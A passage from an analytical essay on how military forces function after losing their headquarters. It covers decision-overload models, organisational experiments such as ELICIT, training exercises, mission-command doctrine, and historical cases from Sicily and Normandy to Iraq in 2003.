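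Common training also helps commanders act together, but it can lead them to make the same mistakes. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Doctrine Publication 1, Naval Warfare*, quotes an American officer, Dudley Knox, who argued in 1915 that unity of effort comes from preparing commanders' minds before a war starts. But officers from one school will tend to make the same guess when they are cut off, so if the school taught them to expect the wrong kind of war, they will tend to make the same wrong guess.

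### How errors overload a headquarters

A headquarters can also fail while everyone in it is alive. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) models how this happens. Kott and his co-authors first presented the basic idea in 2001.

Their headquarters receives orders from a higher authority and requests for decisions from units in the field. Together these make up its workload, x. As the workload rises, the staff have less time for each decision and get more of them wrong. The share of wrong decisions follows an S-shaped curve:

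f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((x − a)/b))

Errors are rare while x is well below a, affect half of all decisions when x equals a, and approach 100 per cent as x rises further. The value of b sets how suddenly the error rate rises. Each wrong command causes trouble in the field, and units respond with K new requests for decisions. Those requests add to the workload, which produces more errors and then more requests.

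An example with invented values shows how abruptly this can happen. Here a is 10 decisions an hour, and b is 1. Each figure is the workload after another round of requests.

| Round | 6 orders an hour, K = 2 | 7 orders an hour, K = 2 | 7 orders an hour, K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 7.1 |
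| 6 | 6.3 | 37.3 | 7.1 |

With K at 2, the headquarters copes with six orders an hour but collapses at seven, and by the fifth round 99 per cent of its decisions are wrong. If the units deal with most bad commands themselves, so that K is 0.2, the same seven orders cause no trouble. Across a range of values, Hubbard and colleagues found that the workload can grow without limit when K is above 1, and that the larger K is, the fewer orders it takes for this to happen. The workload stays bounded when K is below 1, but too many orders can still push the error rate up sharply.

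The authors then simulated a hierarchy with one decision-maker at the top and four at the bottom. As they increased the flow of orders, accuracy held almost steady and then collapsed. An overloaded subordinate sent more requests upward and overloaded the superior, whose mistakes then overloaded the other subordinates. Adding a broker, which steered work away from subordinates who were sending back many requests, let the organization handle more orders before it failed. The authors point out that the broker would also be an excellent target for an enemy.

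Losing part of a staff would lower a, because a smaller staff can handle fewer decisions. In the illustration, the headquarters that copes with six orders an hour collapses if a drops from 10 to 9. Killing some of the staff could therefore do disproportionate damage, particularly where units refer every problem to headquarters.

Hubbard and colleagues recommend mission-type orders, arguing that units that know the goal can often fix a wrong or late command without asking, which would lower K. They varied K in their simulations but did not simulate such orders, and in none of the simulations did an enemy remove the commander. They also tested no real organization. Experiments on individuals support the S-shaped curve, but Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for teams is scarce. They also cite a laboratory test in which operators of a simulated air intercept did better working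 independently.

The model probably overstates the benefits of delegation, because its field units carry out every correct command successfully and never create problems through their own initiative. With subordinates like Steinmetz, delegation could give headquarters more decisions to make.

### Command by permission and command by negation

Under command by permission, a subordinate who sees an opportunity makes a plan, asks the superior for approval and waits for the answer. Under command by negation, the subordinate reports the plan and carries it out when the time comes, unless the superior forbids it. The U.S. Army prefers a form of command by negation where possible.

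An overloaded headquarters can protect itself by ignoring some of its messages. Every ignored message stops a unit from acting under command by permission, but under command by negation the unit goes ahead anyway, so the headquarters can reduce its workload without halting the force. Hubbard and colleagues inferred this from their model and did not test the two procedures against each other.

The difference is greatest when the headquarters is gone. Suppose subordinates propose 100 actions, 80 good and 20 bad, and a superior who reads a proposal always judges it correctly.

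- If headquarters reads half of the proposals, command by permission produces 40 good actions and no bad ones. Command by negation produces 80 good actions and 10 bad ones.
- If headquarters no longer exists, command by permission produces nothing at all. Command by negation produces 80 good actions and 20 bad ones.

In both cases negation is the better rule unless the harm from one bad action exceeds the gain from four good ones. The harm is probably smaller than that for most ambushes and local counter-attacks, but it could easily be greater for a strike on a neutral country or an attack during a ceasefire. A commander might sensibly require permission for such actions and use negation for everything else.

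Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts a project without approval. The superior can stop it later but loses something by doing so, and therefore steps in only when a great deal is at stake. This keeps much of the subordinate's initiative and some of the superior's control, as long as the superior is there to exercise it.

### Links that survive the loss of the top

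Units that have lost their headquarters can still coordinate if they can reach one another. In *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) simulated a six-level hierarchy of about 3,900 people in which each superior had five direct subordinates. They added informal links between people in various patterns, then removed people from the top down.

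Removing the top four levels of a pure hierarchy takes out only 156 people, but it breaks the remaining 3,750 into 625 separate groups of six. Links between colleagues who share the same boss did little to prevent this. With links at every level, including some between distant branches and more of them near the top, the organization began to break up only after the top four levels had gone. About one extra link per person provided most of the benefit. These links also reduced overload at the top by carrying messages that would otherwise have passed through it.

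This is a reason for an army to give company and battalion commanders direct contact with their counterparts in other brigades before a war. However, Dodds and colleagues measured only whether messages could still get through, not whether the survivors would agree on whom to obey.

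## Experiments, exercises and surveys

Dodds and his co-authors tested their networks on simulated people. Other researchers have put real people into small organizations, controlled who could communicate with whom, and measured how well each group solved a problem.

### A game with 68 clues

ELICIT, short for Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust, is a computer game for research on command and control. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts who must work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Each player gets four of the 68 clues, two at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten. Nobody can solve the problem alone. The players sit at separate computers and may not speak, but they can send a clue to another player or post it on a shared screen. Each player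 then submits an answer.

In the hierarchy, an overall leader directs four team leaders, each with three analysts. Each team works on one question, such as who or where, and sees only the shared screen for that question, while the overall leader sees all four. In the alternative, called an edge organization, nobody is in charge and every player sees every screen. The name refers to moving knowledge and authority from an organization's centre to its edges.

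Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people at an American university, most of them graduate students and all with military or government service. Each of four groups played four times, with a different plot each time. Speed was scored on a linear scale from 0, for the longest time any player took to answer (3,896 seconds), to 1, for an instant answer. Edge players averaged 0.47 and players in the hierarchy 0.33, which means edge players answered about nine minutes faster on average. Accuracy was practically the same, at 0.69 for edge players and 0.66 for the hierarchy, out of 1.

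The edge was much faster than the hierarchy only when players could also send each other postcards with their current theory of the whole plot. Two of the groups could do this, though players in the hierarchy could send postcards only to a direct superior or subordinate. With postcards, the hierarchy's speed score was 0.25 and the edge's was 0.47. Without them, both forms scored between 0.45 and 0.47. Postcards improved accuracy in both forms, so passing judgments along a chain of command seems to have been worthwhile but slow.

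These results come from few groups. The sessions without postcards compared doctoral students, who always played as an edge organization, with students from special operations and intelligence, who always played as a hierarchy. Differences between the students could therefore have hidden or created a difference between the two forms of organization. The statistical tests also treated 210 answers as independent, although they came from players in only four groups who had shared clues.

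The other two groups changed form after two sessions. The group that went from hierarchy to edge immediately improved its speed score from 0.16 to 0.40, and reached 0.64 in the next session. The group that went from edge to hierarchy became more than 20 minutes slower, and its score fell from 0.50 to 0.15. It also became less accurate, and needed another session to recover.

This result offers only limited encouragement for a force that loses its headquarters, because the players had about a week between sessions, instructions explaining the new arrangement, and software that gave them access to more information than before. Units that lose their headquarters in an attack usually have less information and no time to prepare. The drop after the opposite change may be more relevant, because it suggests that units which have been running themselves could slow down for a while when a new commander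 takes over.

In Leweling and Nissen's study, when the overall leader missed a session, a team leader moved up and the most experienced analyst took over the team. The study therefore never tested a hierarchy without a leader.

### Suspicion and the return of a centre

Powley and Nissen (2009) used ELICIT to test whether an edge organization depends on trust, in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*. They recruited 136 military officers and government employees and gave groups different instructions. Some groups read that their members shared information freely and wanted to do good. Others read that members often withheld information, that people in earlier sessions had spread false information, and that they should beware of moles.

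Edge groups were faster and more accurate than hierarchies when the instructions encouraged trust. When the instructions encouraged suspicion, the hierarchies were faster and the two were about equally accurate. The hierarchies were nearly as accurate under suspicion as under trust, and Powley and Nissen think that fixed channels and roles protected them. The hierarchies also worked faster under suspicion than under trust, which surprised Powley and Nissen, and they asked for someone to repeat the experiment.

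A few sentences of instructions, not an actual betrayal, made the participants suspicious, so real suspicion could have a larger effect. Forces that had lost their commanders and thought some of their messages were forged would have the freedom of an edge organization, but in the conditions where it did worst.

In a smaller experiment at the University of Southampton, the edge group was again faster. Sorensen and Stanton, in *Comparison of Situational Awareness in Hierarchical C2 and Edge Network Structures*, divided 34 postgraduates into one edge group and one hierarchy. The edge group produced its first correct answer after 952 seconds and the hierarchy after 1,881. The groups' average scores on a test of what each player knew about the plot were nearly identical, at 12.6 and 12.1 out of 21. With only one group of each kind, the difference in speed could easily be due to who was in each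 group.

It is also unclear whether the two forms behave differently. In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen used ELICIT records from seven research teams in Singapore, Portugal, Britain and North America to reconstruct who had actually communicated with whom. They measured how widely each group spread information, how its members interacted, and how it distributed the right to decide. Both forms fell in the same region of these three scales, close to a star network, in which everyone deals mainly with one person at the centre. In five of the seven sets of records, the edge groups were more like a star than the hierarchies were.

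The three researchers attribute the result to the design of the game. ELICIT has one correct answer that never changes, and players find it by combining scattered facts. Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt studied such problems in 1948 and 1951 by comparing groups whose members could communicate only along set lines, such as a chain or a star. Stanton and colleagues take that work to show that a star is best for a problem with a fixed answer, because all the information can flow to one person, who works it out. They suggest replacing the game's plot with an evolving problem that has no fixed end, which would be closer to a battle.

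If they are right, ELICIT is a poor guide to how a leaderless force would fight. But it hints that when nobody is in charge, people create a centre for themselves if the task rewards one. Units that had lost their headquarters might do the same, which would help them coordinate but also give the enemy a new headquarters to look for.

### Officers facing surprises

The US Navy's research office helped fund a long series of experiments called Adaptive Architectures for Command and Control (A2C2), in which military officers fought a simulated war. *Assessments of Simulated Performance of Alternative Architectures for Command and Control* (Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues, 1999) describes two of these experiments.

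In the earlier experiment, nine teams of six officers learned to run a task force under a traditional structure, in which commanders had to combine their forces for most large tasks. The researchers then announced that a conflict elsewhere would take away many of the team's assets, and offered a choice of structures for the smaller force. Two of these were designed with a computer model to give each commander all the assets needed for particular tasks, so that commanders rarely had to coordinate.

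All nine teams kept the traditional structure. They had trained with it, and they argued that having to work together would help them react to surprises and stop commanders from thinking only about their own tasks. They also did better with it than with the model's four-commander design, but perhaps only because their training had not prepared them for that design.

The next experiment corrected the training and compared three structures. Its 54 officers had to capture two beaches, a hill, a port and an airport in a sequence they knew in advance. Missile sites also appeared at times and places they could not predict. The missile-site scores in the table combine the number of sites destroyed with the accuracy of the attacks.

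| Average result | Six commanders, little coordination needed | Six commanders, much coordination needed | Four commanders, little coordination needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on planned tasks | 91% | 84% | 80% |
| Score against anti-ship missile sites | 219 | 289 | 188 |
| Score against anti-aircraft missile sites | 116 | 156 | 125 |
| Enemy attacks that got through | 6.1 | 6.2 | 11.3 |

Self-sufficient commanders did best on the planned tasks, while commanders used to coordinating did best against the surprises. This pattern is only suggestive, because the differences on the missile sites could be due to chance and the evidence for those on the planned tasks is barely stronger. If it holds, it complicates the usual case for delegation. A unit that has everything it needs can carry on with the plan alone, but its commander gets less practice at working with neighbours, which may be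 most useful when the plan fails.

The structures differed clearly only in how many enemy attacks got through. The four-person teams, which had a third fewer commanders, did almost as well as the traditional structure on the planned tasks but let through nearly twice as many attacks. Hocevar and colleagues could not tell whether overwork or a lack of coordination caused this.

A force that lost a third of its commanders might also keep advancing while its defences weakened. It would probably do worse than these teams, however, because the teams had trained for a four-commander structure and no member had to take over a dead colleague's forces during a battle.

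### Replacing people and losing messages

Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, studied turnover in 109 groups of four people, who wrote a small computer program together and communicated only by text message. In some groups, everyone could write to everyone. In others, three members could write only to a fourth, the hub. After a practice task, the researchers replaced one member of some groups, without warning, with a stranger who had the same training. In some of the hub groups, they replaced the hub.

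Replacing a member helped the groups with a hub and hurt the fully connected ones. The researchers estimate that, compared with similar groups that kept all their members, groups with a hub made about 1.6 fewer errors after a replacement and fully connected groups made about 0.7 more. These effects are fairly large, since the average for all groups was two errors. The difference in effect between the two kinds of group is statistically significant. A second task, thinking up improvements to the program, produced the same pattern.

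Argote and colleagues attribute this result to how easily a newcomer could see what to do. In a group with a hub, the newcomer knew immediately whom to write to, and the others sent the newcomer a larger share of their messages. The fully connected groups had divided the work by who was good at what, which a newcomer could not see. Armies have a similar reason for standard posts and procedures, which let a sergeant from another company take over a platoon. A team that has developed its own way of working may perform better while it stays together, but may find it harder to recover when members are replaced.

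The newcomer in this experiment arrived immediately and received the same specialized information as the person who left. But a unit whose commander dies may wait hours for a successor, and it loses whatever only the commander knew.

The available test of lost messages, Chan and Ivanic's (2010) *Connections between communications and social networks using ELICIT*, used simulated players. Each player passed on a clue only with a certain probability, to imitate a poor network that drops some messages. While preparing the tests, Chan and Ivanic noticed that a larger network with several copies of each clue stayed about as accurate when more messages went missing, but duplicates of irrelevant clues slowed the players down. This supports telling many people the commander's intent before a battle, and keeping it short.

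Chan and Ivanic also scattered players at random over an area and let each one reach only those within a given range. With 51 players, the range had to be a little over a quarter of the area's width before any player could almost certainly get a message to any other, directly or through other players. Below that range, the chance of a connected network drops steeply, so an enemy whose jamming gradually shortens the range of a force's radios could split the force quite suddenly. A force that lost some of its radios would also need more range to stay connected, because the remaining ones would be farther apart.

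None of these experiments removed the leader from a group of people halfway through a task and left the post empty, as a successful decapitation does. They also left out fear. The players worked for course credit or small prizes, the fictional terrorists in ELICIT did nothing to disrupt the analysts, and a missile hit in the naval simulation only lowered a score. The experiments are evidence of how calm people handle information, but not of whether a frightened lieutenant with no orders and several friends dead would attack, wait or go home.

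### Why exercises seldom kill the headquarters

Field exercises are closer to war at least in that the enemy can think. At the US Army's combat training centres, whole brigades spend two weeks or more fighting a trained opposing force. These centres could provide the best peacetime evidence on what happens when units lose their command posts, but their exercises are not set up to produce much of it.

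Justin Lynch, who took part in several such exercises as a soldier, explains the reasons in *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts* (2026). Brigades and divisions usually set up large groups of connected tents, vehicles and generators, which a capable enemy would find and destroy in the first hours of a war. The organizers know this, but staffs rarely get a chance to practise together, and the training centres judge them mainly on how well they plan. After a simulated strike, the staff lose hours of that practice while they treat casualties and move. If the centres took destroyed command posts out of the exercise for a time, as they do with many other casualties, a brigade's staff could spend most of the exercise recovering from attacks.

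The exercises therefore show how a brigade fights with its headquarters working. Lynch gives no figures for how often the opposing force hits a command post or how long units take to recover, and he writes about destroyed headquarters, not jammed radios. He wants the opposing force to attack any command post it finds through a realistic search, and staff to remain casualties for as long as front-line troops do. If the training centres adopted this, they would also begin to collect the missing evidence.

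According to the U.S. Army's *The Role of the CTCP in a LSCO Environment*, a battalion's personnel and supply staff run a second command post, which follows the battle and prepares to take over the main post's functions. The same staff coordinate supplies, control supply traffic and arrange the evacuation of casualties. After a strike on the main post, they would also have to direct the battle, just when casualties were likely to be highest. In the overload model of Hubbard and his co-authors, a headquarters in this situation starts to make errors faster than it can correct them.

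According to Small Wars Journal, an online military magazine, units at the training centres have consistently had trouble with transitions in command even without such a strike, and digital command systems have made the problem worse. One trainer who observes and coaches these units said he could use the same review slides for any unit in the army by changing a few details.

Exercises can reproduce confusion, tiredness and a cunning opponent, but participants know that the casualties are simulated and that the exercise will end on schedule. This probably makes initiative look easier than it is in war, because a captain whose risky decision fails in training faces a critical review rather than the possible deaths of much of the company.

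### The gap between doctrine and practice

Soldiers can't rely on a habit of initiative they never formed, so the freedom they have in their everyday work matters. In 2019 General Mark Milley, the US Army's Chief of Staff, said in an article published by the Army that it preached mission command but did not always practice it day to day. He wanted officers to use it even for administrative tasks, because the Army would have to fight that way.

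General Stephen Townsend, who was in charge of the army's training and doctrine, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". The article calls the problem a "say-do gap". Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which over the years had taken away junior leaders' opportunities to lead. Inside Defense reported that Townsend also told an industry audience an "alarming number" of people in uniform doubted that the army consistently practised mission command. He thought majors and colonels in particular needed to change their thinking.

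These admissions are credible, since generals seldom gain by saying that their own army ignores its doctrine. But Townsend was also promoting a new edition of the manual, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of the old one, and "an alarming number" is not a measurement. A review in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, is somewhat more systematic. It analysed 52 student research papers on mission command and found that one recurring obstacle was excessive bureaucracy in garrison (at the home base in peacetime). The papers can identify obstacles, but students who choose to write about mission command may be unusually interested in its failures, so establishing how many soldiers face those obstacles would require a survey of a representative sample.

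Besides the bureaucracy at the home base, units often faced tighter control from their commanders in war, argues Ryan Orsini, an army officer, in The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*. In Iraq and Afghanistan the army spread its units widely and used the language of mission command, but headquarters had so much information that they tended to keep control. When budgets were tight in the 1990s and 2010s, the army also centralized the planning of training. Orsini attributes both to a recurring preference for technology and efficiency. He accepts that central control is sometimes necessary, but warns that each period of it produces leaders who have only partly learned to work without it.

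This resembles what Sigg found in German divisions with good radios. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation on the day of an attack would come too late to help much in this situation.

Orsini also distinguishes trust within a unit, which soldiers build by working with a particular commander, from institutional trust, which is their confidence that the army as a whole will let them use their initiative. He thinks the 2019 manual explains well how to build trust within a unit but that the army has no equivalent guide for institutional trust. In his view, soldiers lose institutional trust when a chief of staff condemns micromanagement but they keep receiving detailed instructions.

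The difference matters most when a trusted commander dies. Subordinates then have to rely on the army as an institution, and those who doubt that it means what it says have a reason to wait for orders.

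## Units cut off from command, 1940 to 2003

Soldiers in real wars have often lost touch with their commanders while an enemy was trying to kill them, a situation the laboratories and training centres left out. The cases below differ in what the soldiers lost, what their superiors had told and trained them to do, what they did, and how it turned out.

### Sicily, July 1943

The Allied invasion of Sicily began with a night parachute drop. Colonel James Gavin's reinforced regiment of the US 82nd Airborne Division was to seize the high ground at Piano Lupo, near a road junction, and stop enemy reserves from reaching the American beaches around Gela. High winds and pilots with little practice flying in formation at night scattered the regiment along 65 miles of the island. According to *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the officers who built the American airborne forces, 88 per cent of the men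 landed off target, and only one of twelve infantry companies came down near its objective. Gavin found about 15 men and was not sure he was in Sicily.

The men had lost their units and most of their officers, but they had expected a scattered drop and understood the overall mission. Their orders were to attack the enemy wherever they met him, whatever his strength. Nobody had warned them about German tanks, because the warning might have revealed that the Allies were reading German codes.

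*The Assault*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, reports that one group of 85 men seized a bridge over the Acate River, about 40 men attacked a crossroads defended by pillboxes, and others cut communication lines and ambushed small parties. Enemy commanders thought that several divisions had landed. But fewer than 200 of the 3,400 paratroopers were on the high ground that was the regiment's main objective, and most groups were fighting elsewhere.

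The next day Gavin walked west, collecting men as he went, and ran into a German column at Biazzo Ridge. He attacked it with some 250 paratroopers and a few stray infantrymen until heavy tanks drove them back. He had sent staff officers to ask for help from the US 45th Division's headquarters, a few miles away, which provided anti-tank guns, eleven tanks, and parties to direct artillery and naval gunfire. With that help his men scattered the Germans in the evening. *The Axis Threat*, from the same official history, credits the stand with prompting the German commander to break off his attack near Gela, although the commander had also lost almost a third of his tanks to other American units. Gavin's initiative got the paratroopers to the ridge, but they would probably have lost it without help from an intact division nearby.

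Senior officers disagreed about the value of the drop. The British general Frederick Browning estimated that the paratroopers had sped up the landing and advance by about 48 hours, but he was an airborne officer and wanted more such operations. The scattering worried Eisenhower enough that he recommended against using whole airborne divisions.

A second regiment, of about 2,000 men, followed on the night of 11 July. General Matthew Ridgway, the division's commander, had obtained the navy's promise not to fire on the planes, and General Patton had ordered his commanders to warn their anti-aircraft gunners. Ridgway checked six gun crews himself and found one that had not received the warning. When the planes arrived, shortly after a German air raid, a single machine gun opened fire and almost every Allied gun on the coast and offshore joined in. *Airborne Reinforcement*, the next chapter of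 the official history, gives the losses as 23 of 144 aircraft and 229 paratroopers killed, wounded or missing. On the ground, American soldiers shot at a chaplain who had shouted the password, apparently because units had different passwords. By late the next afternoon only 555 men of the regiment were ready to fight.

This happened even though Ridgway and his superiors were alive and had sent out warnings. A force without a headquarters would find it even harder to tell its gunners that friendly forces were coming.

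### Normandy, June 1944

Before the Normandy landings, commanders changed the paratroopers' instructions, telling them to move at night and avoid large enemy groups. Clouds and anti-aircraft fire again scattered the planes. The 101st Airborne Division dropped 6,600 men on 6 June. About 1,100 of them were in organized groups when the first troops landed from the sea, and 2,500 were by midnight. The 82nd could account for only 30 per cent of its men that evening. Some units landed closer to their drop zones. Haskew counts 60 planeloads, of the 118 meant for one of the 82nd's zones, that landed within about a mile of it.

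Most of the objectives in the table come from *The Airborne Assault*, the US Army's official account of the drops. The plan was to complete these tasks by dawn.

| Objective | Planned force | Outcome on 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| Two northern exits from Utah Beach | Battalion | About 75 men seized both in the morning |
| Southern exit at Pouppeville | Company | A mixed group from another regiment took it at noon |
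| Southern exit at Houdienville | Company | Paratroopers arrived at 1.30 p.m. |
| Lock on the Douve River | Battalion | Fifty men took it, and others helped to hold it |
| Two bridges at le Port | Battalion | About 50 men crossed, then fell back to the near bank |
| Road bridge north of Carentan | Battalion | Nobody reached it |
| Sainte-Mère-Église | Battalion | A quarter of the battalion took it before dawn |
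| Bridge at la Fière | Company, with a regiment on the far bank | Several groups took it and lost it within about an hour |
| Bridge at Chef-du-Pont | Part of a battalion | A mixed force secured it late in the day |
| Bridge at Pont l'Abbé | Regiment | The group that wanted to attack it was too weak |

The groups that took objectives were often about a fifth of the planned size. Many of the men had never met their leader and were fighting for an objective originally assigned to another unit.

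They also duplicated each other's work, much as Bolton and Farrell's model of firms without communication would predict. General Maxwell Taylor, who commanded the 101st, did not know where his battalions were, so he sent a group to Pouppeville. Colonel Robert Sink, a regimental commander, sent a second group there for the same reason, and it arrived after American troops had taken the town. Neither man knew that the battalion originally responsible for the southern exits had assembled 200 men and was on its way to the other southern exit.

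The failure at the la Fière bridge was more serious. Around noon, men from three regiments cleared the near bank, and Captain F. V. Schwartzwalder crossed with 80 soldiers. He decided his main task was still to join a battalion of his regiment farther west, and he left as German shells began to fall. Another battalion had promised to take over the far bank but had not arrived, so twelve men were left to hold it. They stopped two tanks before the Germans drove them off, and the division needed four days to regain both ends of the bridge. The army's historians partly blamed the loss on groups having only a vague idea of what their neighbours were doing. Schwartzwalder followed his original mission, but a commander in touch with both banks would surely have told him to stay.

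A smaller incident shows how hard recall can be even over short distances. Paratroopers captured four German guns about 1,000 yards from Sink's command post. The lieutenant left in charge doubted he could hold them and began destroying them. Sink, who had hardly any artillery, sent word to save the guns, but his message arrived in time for only one.

Some isolated leaders did get information from outside. Colonel Howard Johnson was unsure how to use his few men until he heard the BBC's midday news. The broadcast gave him no orders, but it reported that the invasion his regiment was supposed to support was going to plan. He then went ahead with the regiment's mission.

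The scattered landings made it hard for German commanders to judge the size of the attack, and their troops mostly stayed in their defences. The official historians think this confusion more than offset the Americans' weakness, because small groups could hold positions that should have required battalions. At la Fière, where the Germans attacked in strength, the men on the far bank could not hold. The day's results are therefore a poor guide to how improvised groups would do against an enemy that recovered quickly.

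### France, May 1940

In May 1940 most French commanders were alive, but many could not find out what was happening or reach their troops in time. General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, had no radio at his command post and relied on messengers and personal visits, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan*. Radios were scarce throughout the army, and regiments lost contact with their divisional headquarters.

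The French had trained for a "methodical battle", in which units advanced from one line on the map to the next on a strict timetable. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* puts spending on communications equipment at 0.15 per cent of the army's budget between 1923 and 1939. This low spending suited the doctrine, because units following a fixed timetable need few messages unless the enemy disrupts it.

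General Erwin Rommel's first troops crossed the River Meuse at Houx before midnight on 12 May 1940. The French corps commander heard of it at seven the next morning, and his army commander did not learn how serious it was until that evening. At Sedan, farther south, one French general did not counter-attack until late on the morning of 14 May, and another not until the 15th. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* treats this slowness as the most striking feature of the French response. The Germans only narrowly won the race for the ridge at Sedan that Lythgoe describes, so even a small delay mattered. The Germans broke through to the Channel and encircled the Allied armies in Belgium.

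The French army fought well elsewhere that week. At Gembloux in central Belgium, on 14 and 15 May, the French First Army was waiting in strongpoints when General Erich Hoepner attacked with two armoured divisions. Hoepner was too bold. He did not wait for the two infantry divisions that were on their way to him, and French artillery shattered his assault (Intersec, 2024). The historian Jeffery Gunsburg considers Gembloux a fair test of French tactical ability, and Intersec argues that Sedan was unsuitable for comparing the two doctrines.

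So French methods worked against attacks on prepared positions but failed when the enemy appeared somewhere unexpected and commanders had to change the plan quickly. Doctrine probably contributed to the failure, but it wasn't the only difference between the armies. The New York Review of Books notes that French commanders had also let their conscripts sit idle from September 1939 until the attack. Soldiers with so little training might have reacted slowly under any doctrine.

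### Iraq, March and April 2003

The US-led invasion of Iraq opened with an air strike meant to kill Saddam Hussein, but it hit a house he had reportedly not visited since 1995. Saddam then hid by moving between ordinary houses in Baghdad. Ministers he wanted to see had to travel in cars with black curtains, changing cars on the way, and could not bring a telephone or even a watch. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study based on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi leaders, found that these precautions generally worked but left the regime with little knowledge of the battle or control over it.

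Iraqi officers had learned not to act alone. Saddam feared a coup more than an invasion, and he restricted training because troops on manoeuvres might turn on him. In the Republican Guard, his best-equipped force, a division commander needed Baghdad's approval to move a brigade. The commander of the Guard's Baghdad Division told interviewers that officers who made decisions without approval would be punished. At least five security organizations watched each senior commander. One corps commander made sure that all the spies, including those he was not supposed to know about, attended his staff meetings so that nobody would suspect him of plotting. Another had to send out scouts to find the Iraqi units on either side of him.

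General Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard corps commander, still showed initiative, but fear of punishment limited him to what he could hide. He guessed correctly that the main American force would come up the west side of the Euphrates River and through a gap near the city of Karbala, and he ordered troops across the river to block it. His superior cancelled the order because Saddam had forbidden the Guard to cross, but Hamdani had already moved two battalions and did not mention them. He was refused a third. As late as 2 and 3 April, during the final American drive on Baghdad, he was still asking permission to move brigades, while his superiors prepared for an attack from Jordan that never came.

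These restrictions alone do not explain the Guard's collapse, because the Al-Nida Division also collapsed even though its commander had unusual freedom. He came from Tikrit, the home of Saddam's most trusted officers. He ran his own training, rearranged his defences without asking, and spoke directly to other division commanders during the war. His division also had the best equipment in the army. It started the war with 13,000 soldiers and reached its final positions in Baghdad with fewer than 1,000, without engaging American ground forces. Most of the men deserted after air attacks. In one case, bombs hit an artillery battalion's guns, ammunition and soldiers at once, although the battalion had hidden them in three separate places.

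This case is an imperfect test of mission command because the commander's freedom may not have extended to his battalions. It does show that a general who is free to decide can still run out of soldiers willing to carry out his decisions. The interviews need some caution, since defeated generals had a strong motive to blame Saddam.

### Loyalty, fear and belief

Armies often cite the German army's endurance in the Second World War as evidence for Auftragstaktik, but scholars have offered other explanations. In 1948 the American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, drawing largely on interviews with prisoners, argued that German soldiers kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the few men around them. Later historians, including Omer Bartov, objected that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed those small groups faster than new ones could form. They put more weight on ideology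 and on harsh discipline, including thousands of executions.

Coercion and belief can keep people fighting. The Iraqis who fought hardest in 2003 were the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia loyal to the regime. Under its 1998 regulations, a section commander faced execution if his section was defeated, a platoon commander if two of his sections were, and any fighter if he hesitated. The militia also offered cash and land, and its leaders taught that an Arab warrior's spirit could overcome superior firepower. Its men were still charging tanks in pick-up trucks long after most of the Republican Guard had quit. Thousands of them died, and the Joint Center for Operational Analysis judges that they had virtually no effect on the conventional war.

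The paratroopers fit the theory of small-group loyalty less well, because the drop separated them from their friends and they fought beside strangers. Something broader must have replaced personal ties, perhaps pride in being paratroopers or confidence that any other paratrooper had the same training. They were also volunteers, and they couldn't easily leave once they had landed behind enemy lines.

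These explanations cover why soldiers fight, but not where they go or what they try to do there, which seem to depend on doctrine and briefing. Captain Charles Shettle landed in Normandy and found two officers and twelve men from a battalion of several hundred. He still set out for the bridges at le Port because they were his battalion's objective. Loyalty or fear might have made him fight, but he could not have chosen le Port without knowing the plan. The Fedayeen were willing to fight but lacked a useful plan, while Hamdani was not allowed to carry out the good plan he had.

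The evidence for even this more modest claim in favor of doctrine comes from soldiers whose higher command was intact. In Normandy one general died in a glider landing, but the commanders of both divisions survived and were on the ground with their men. Gliders brought guns, warships fired on request, and an infantry division was coming up from the beach. Taylor thought his division could not have lasted much more than 24 hours without support.

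A drop at Avellino, Italy, in September 1943 comes closer to the case of a force left on its own. A battalion of 640 men was to seize a crossroads about 20 miles beyond the Allied beachhead at Salerno. The planes scattered it over a hundred square miles of mountains, and the Germans captured its commander. The men raided supply trains, truck convoys and outposts in groups of five to twenty, and 510 of them got back to Allied lines over the next two months. Their initiative saved most of the battalion and caused the Germans some trouble, but too few men reached Avellino to take the crossroads. They also had friendly lines to return to, which survivors of a general collapse might lack.

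### The cases that nobody records

When soldiers succeed on their own initiative, they leave witnesses, medals and regimental histories, and armies use their example in teaching. In *For This Challenge, I Had Come Three Thousand Miles and Thirty-six Years*, Gavin explained that he took a cameraman to Sicily because he felt photographs would be important for morale. Newspapers later made the 101st famous for holding the surrounded Belgian town of Bastogne in December 1944. *The Airborne Mafia* points out that the popular version tends to leave out the tanks and heavy artillery that fought beside the paratroopers.

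Failures are harder to study because a group that was killed or captured in its first hour left no report of what it had been trying to do. The 82nd listed about 1,200 men as missing from the initial landings in Normandy. Some of them may have shown as much initiative as Shettle but met a stronger enemy.

If successful groups are more likely to leave written accounts, the record can exaggerate how often initiative works. Suppose that 100 isolated groups act on their own initiative and 20 succeed. If 18 of the successes but only 8 of the failures leave a written account, a historian will find 26 accounts, 18 of them describing a success. Initiative will seem to work about 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. A fair comparison would also need to include groups that stayed where they were and waited for help, but few people write about them.

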